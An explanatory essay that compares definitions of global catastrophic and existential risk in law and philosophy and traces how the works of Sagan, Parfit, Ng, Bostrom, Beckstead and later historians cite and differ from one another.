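In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence act. The Risk Management Act required the government to assess the worst dangers and plan for them. It separately defines two terms used throughout this literature. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization on a global scale. An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction.

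The first definition resembles that of the Oxford volume, without the numbers. The second is much narrower than Bostrom's because it excludes every future in which people survive. An official can apply it without asking what humanity's potential is, and Cremer and Kemp also recommended keeping that question separate.

The research organization RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. It covered six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and artificial intelligence. Posner had discussed most of these, as well as particle accelerator accidents, which the assessment left out.

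Other laws use similar words for much smaller events. A California law of September 2025 on advanced AI defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is sensible for requiring companies to report their precautions, but its number of deaths is 200,000 times lower than the level at which the Oxford editors were sure that a disaster was a global catastrophe.

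### Three events under each definition

The table compares the 1918 influenza, which killed at most 5 per cent of humanity, with two hypothetical catastrophes. One is a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, a quarter of humanity. The other is a world dictatorship that kills few people but controls everyone else for ever.

| Definition | 1918 influenza | Nuclear war | Permanent dictatorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
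| Posner's book: could end advanced civilization or worse | No | Only if it ends civilization | Only if it ends civilization |
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013: extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | No | Only if humanity never recovers | Yes |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: serious global harm, such as 10 million deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not by its deaths |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2016: 10% of people, or comparable damage | No | Yes | Only as comparable damage |
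| US law, global catastrophic risk: significant harm to civilization | Arguable | Yes | Probably |
| US law, existential risk: human extinction | No | No | No |
| Shulman and Thornley: 5 billion deaths | No | No | No |

The nuclear war passes three of the seven tests and fails two, and the results of the other two depend on what happens afterwards. This is awkward for anyone who has to classify a disaster in advance. Under Bostrom's definition, the same war is classified differently depending on whether the survivors rebuild. A definition based on deaths can be applied without knowing that, but it puts a war that humanity forgets within a few centuries in the same category as one that ends civilization for good.

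Posner's test has a different weakness. He chose hazards by their worst case, so a hazard can qualify because of an outcome that will almost certainly not happen. He also applied the test loosely. Parson points out that the climate catastrophe in Posner's calculations is a permanent loss of 20 per cent of economic output, which would be grave but far short of the end of civilization. If growth of 2 per cent a year continued, the world would regain its earlier income in little more than a decade.

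The definitions differ most clearly on the dictatorship. A definition based on deaths cannot include it, and Bostrom's includes it only if life under permanent control counts as a drastic loss. The Oxford volume's broad phrase about human well-being can cover it, and Bostrom and Ćirković listed totalitarianism among their hazards. RAND's six hazards do not include it. The omission is reasonable for an agency that has to prepare for emergencies, since food stocks and vaccines do not help against a regime. But the statutory category therefore leaves out one of the disasters for which Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk.

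## How the texts are connected and where they differ

These texts cite one another surprisingly little. Their writers may have read a good deal that they did not cite, but the reference lists suggest that the early literature had several separate beginnings.

### Who cited whom

Ng's 1991 paper has nine references. Seven are to his own work, and the other two are to an article by the economist John Chipman and to Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*. One of the seven discusses the theory of population ethics that Parfit had looked for in *Reasons and Persons*, so Ng knew the book. But he cited neither Parfit's page on extinction nor Sagan's article, which was only six years old when he submitted his paper.

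The reference list in Bostrom's 2002 paper has 104 entries, none of them by Schell, Sagan, Parfit or Ng. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote fifteen of them, and Robin Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight. Many of the rest concern nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Bostrom mentioned nuclear winter without citing a source, and his references on nuclear war include Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. He referred readers to Leslie for the ethics of extinction.

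Matheny seems to have been the first to combine these lines of argument, in his 2007 article on asteroids. He also cited three chapters of the Oxford volume, which had not yet been published. A year later, Matheny, Ćirković and Anders Sandberg invoked Sagan in an article carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead argued that what matters most, in expectation, is how our actions affect the long-term course of civilization. The thesis draws on a narrower set of texts than Matheny's article. It cites five of Bostrom's papers and Ng's paper on Parfit, but not Ng's paper on extinction.

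| Later text | Schell 1982 | Sagan 1983 | Parfit 1984 | Ng 1991 | Leslie 1996 | Bostrom 2002 | Posner 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ng 1991 | No | No | No | – | – | – | – |
| Bostrom 2002 | No | No | No | No | Yes | – | – |
| Matheny 2007 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckstead 2013 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Beckstead wrote that he had searched the philosophy and economics literature and found little discussion of his question. He thought academics might neglect it because it doesn't fit into any one field. His own work supports this explanation, since he spent two chapters on infinite value without mentioning Ng's paper on the same problem.

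Some of the authors had closer personal ties than their references suggest. The philosopher John Broome commented on Ng's 1991 paper and, two decades later, on early chapters of Beckstead's thesis. Bostrom and Parfit advised Beckstead. In August 2013 Beckstead presented his argument in an online lecture for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Seth Baum attended, according to GCRI's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*.

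Two years after the lecture, Baum (2015) listed Sagan, Ng, Bostrom and Beckstead in a footnote to *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*. He grouped them with Parfit, Matheny, Isaac Asimov and others as scholars who had advanced a single argument over several decades. For Bostrom, he sensibly cited *Astronomical Waste* (2003) rather than the 2002 paper, in which Bostrom had given the value of future generations only one sentence.

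The earlier lists suggest that this work began independently in several places and that later authors connected it, although Baum's footnote could give the impression of a continuous tradition. Schell and Sagan began with nuclear war. Parfit and Ng came from population ethics and welfare economics, Leslie and Bostrom from the doomsday argument and speculation about future technology, and Posner from the economics of law.

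Philosophers have since shortened the list again. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, names Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's thesis as precedents. Longtermism is the view that it is extremely important to make the far future go better, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) lists Bostrom, Beckstead, Ord and a few others as its recent proponents. The word "recent" partly justifies leaving out Sagan and Ng, but a reader who started with these papers might well conclude that the argument began in Oxford around 2003.

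### The four main authors compared

| | Sagan 1983 | Ng 1991 | Bostrom 2002 | Beckstead 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard in view | Nuclear war | Anything that might end humanity, such as nuclear power or genetic engineering | A general class, with nanotechnology ranked first | Anything with a lasting effect on the future |
| What is lost | Future people, culture and the work of our ancestors | Expected welfare | Humanity's potential | Part or all of the value of the future |
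| How the future is measured | 500 trillion people over ten million years | Welfare, weighted by the probability of survival | No measurement | The sum of the value of successive periods |
| Decision rule | Contemplate the worst if its probability is not extremely small | Maximize expected welfare | Maxipok | Do what is best, in expectation, for the long-term course of civilization |
| Remedy | Cut arsenals by more than 90% | Great caution, but no specific measure | Research, international action and, as a last resort, force | Reduce existential risk, or improve education, values and institutions |

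### One danger or many

Because Sagan wrote about one danger, he could propose a specific remedy and even a specific number of warheads. Bostrom grouped dangers by their possible outcome. In *Introduction*, an editorial for a special issue of the journal *Futures*, Baum and Tonn (2015) justify this grouping by pointing out that very different threats could all lead to the collapse of global civilization or to extinction. An essay in The New York Review of Books mentions an early step in this direction, a letter to Einstein in which Russell predicted that biological warfare would eventually threaten humanity as nuclear weapons did.

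Grouping the dangers makes it easier to compare them and to notice measures that would help against several, such as a well-stocked shelter, but no single measure would work against them all. Baum sorts the dangers into eight categories, and his examples of costly countermeasures include giving up dangerous technologies, imposing aggressive quarantines and leaving a time capsule in space. Someone who accepts maxipok still has to study each danger separately, as Sagan studied smoke and soot.

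### Extinction and worse futures

Sagan and Ng asked whether humanity would survive, and Bostrom also considered permanent losses of its potential. Beckstead treated any lasting change in how well the future goes as the same kind of gain or loss. He reasoned that an existential risk of a given percentage lowers the expected value of the future by that percentage, so making the whole future slightly better can matter as much as reducing the risk.

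Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and its future is worth 1,000 if it does. The expected value is 900. Raising either the chance of survival to 90.9 per cent or the value of the future to 1,010 increases the expected value to 909.

Beckstead distinguished such trajectory changes from speeding up development. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so a little later, and the world would have ended up in much the same place. But another group of men could easily have written a different US Constitution, and the existing one is now hard to change. Beckstead thought moral values and social norms might persist in a similar way, because people who grow up with a bad norm may not see it as a problem.

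Ng's formula already contained part of this idea, since it implies that a small permanent gain in welfare can outweigh a small risk of extinction. Beckstead turned the idea into an alternative to maxipok, concluding that we should focus on trajectory changes in general rather than only on minimizing existential risk.

In practice Beckstead stayed close to Bostrom. He thought reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, because it helps even if we know very little about what that future will be like. Smaller trajectory changes are hard to plan, and he pointed out that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. He recommended broad measures such as better education, science and political institutions. That advice is reasonable, but supporters of almost any good cause could claim to follow it.

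### Policy advice and moral theory

Sagan wanted governments to change their nuclear strategy, and he left most of his moral assumptions unstated. Beckstead did nearly the opposite. He set aside the question of how much present people should sacrifice and spent most of his thesis on the assumptions needed to value the future. He divided history into long periods, of perhaps 100 or 1,000 years, and assumed the following:

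- **Additionality:** a period in which people live good lives goes better than one in which nothing of value happens.
- **Period Independence:** how much a period adds to the value of history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods.
- **Temporal Impartiality:** the value of a period doesn't depend on when it occurs.
- **Risk Neutrality:** an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

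Under these assumptions, a future that lasts a thousand times as long and goes equally well is worth about a thousand times as much. Sagan's 500 trillion people matter in the way he suggested only if something like Additionality, Period Independence and Temporal Impartiality is true. Stating the assumptions separately lets critics say which ones they reject. Someone with a person-affecting view can deny Additionality, and someone with a pure time preference can deny Temporal Impartiality.

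A different critic might say that once there have been enough good lives, each additional one adds less value. This denies Period Independence. Beckstead objected that what we ought to do would then depend on how well things went in the distant past. If archaeologists discovered that a forgotten civilization had flourished for ages, preventing extinction today would become less important. The objection is good because it is hard to see why an excavation should affect the case for preventing a nuclear war.

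Beckstead also found that his own assumptions had a consequence he couldn't comfortably accept. If there is no upper limit to how good the future can be, and it might be infinitely good, then any chance of infinite value, however small, is better than any finite benefit. He called this fanaticism. We would have to choose between health programmes by asking which was more likely to lead to an infinitely good future, and ignore how many lives each would save.

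We can avoid fanaticism by setting a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. But then we must sometimes turn down a vastly better prize because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower. Beckstead had no solution. He proposed assuming no limit in ordinary cases but a limit when comparing finite with infinite values, and he admitted that these assumptions contradict each other.

Schell had raised a version of this problem in 1982 by treating the stake as infinite, and Ng had tried to remove it in 1991. All three struggled with the problem over about thirty years, apparently without using one another's work on it.

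Beckstead called his arguments highly speculative and said he had no great confidence in his conclusion. Yet it led him to write, for example, that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. This depends on how the effects of saving a life spread over centuries. Because nobody knows how large or beneficial those effects are, as he acknowledged, the argument is far too weak a basis for deciding where to send aid.

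At the 2013 lecture, listeners asked whether people today should make great sacrifices for future generations. GCRI reports that Beckstead didn't commit himself to this, and that some measures, such as better education and less corruption, could help both present and future people.

Baum himself accepted the argument from the far future. He based his appeal to nearer-term benefits partly on a survey in which people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8 per cent a year. At that rate, one life today counts as much as about 2,200 lives in a hundred years. He also found that almost all the identifiable risk comes from catastrophes that could happen soon, so most precautions also protect people now alive. He recommended building precautions into things people already do, for example by preparing for storm surges as part of ordinary urban planning. He made an exception for some of the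 most expensive measures, such as advanced refuges.

### How historians tell the story

Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) traces the idea of human extinction to the Enlightenment. Moynihan distinguishes a religious apocalypse, in which the end of the world fulfils a moral order, from extinction, after which the universe would carry on with nobody in it to care about right and wrong. He argues that once thinkers stopped assuming that nature would always preserve reason and value, people could see themselves as responsible for protecting both. In his account, today's researchers continue a project more than two centuries old.

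Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) dates the main changes later. Torres argues that Christian beliefs kept most people in the West from taking extinction seriously until the nineteenth century, when physicists concluded that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. Nuclear weapons then made extinction seem an immediate danger. Torres traces the history of the ethics of extinction separately. Some people have thought extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example through violent deaths, while others, including Schell, Parfit and Sagan, have seen a further loss in the absence of later generations.

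The two historians are partly answering different questions, since people can recognize that extinction would be terrible long before they think it might happen. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, that for a utilitarian a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. The moral claim is therefore older than the nuclear age, but there is little sign in the reference lists that Ng, Bostrom or Beckstead inherited it. The only philosopher from before 1900 whom any of them listed is Arthur Schopenhauer, so if they were continuing an Enlightenment project, they mostly did so without citing it.

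The historians also differ on how much transhumanism matters. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history named after Bostrom's remark about past catastrophes, Simon Beard and Torres divide the field into three waves. In the first, during the 2000s, a small group that included Bostrom developed the idea of existential risk from a transhumanist perspective. In the second, from the late 2000s, these researchers sought a wider audience, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to identify how people can do the most good, adopted their cause. A third wave, since the late 2010s, has brought in researchers who are often indifferent or hostile to transhumanism and who pay more attention to how complex systems fail.

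Beard and Torres give transhumanists a founding role in the field, whereas in Moynihan's longer history they arrive late. Cremer and Kemp think that transhumanists still influence the field, and that forces within it resist the diversity Beard and Torres describe.

Bostrom's references and his emphasis on posthumanity support Beard and Torres's account of his 2002 paper, but their account fits the moral argument less well. Sagan, Parfit and Ng had already argued for the value of a long future, and Matheny cited all three during the first wave. Beckstead's references are mostly to moral philosophy, decision theory and psychology. Ng had also written about transforming human beings, so even that interest wasn't confined to the transhumanist movement. Transhumanism probably shaped the definition of existential risk much more than the reasons for caring about extinction.

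*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) adds statistics to these histories. It analysed 3,437 documents from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, using bibliographic coupling, which links two documents when both cite the same source. The analysis found ten clusters of research that correspond to major risks. This suggests that researchers still work largely hazard by hazard, even though they now share a name for the whole field.

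The early texts have few references in common. Ng's 1991 paper and Bostrom's 2002 paper share none. Ng's paper and Beckstead's thesis share one, Ng's own paper on Parfit. Bostrom's paper and Beckstead's thesis also share only one, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which they cite in different editions.
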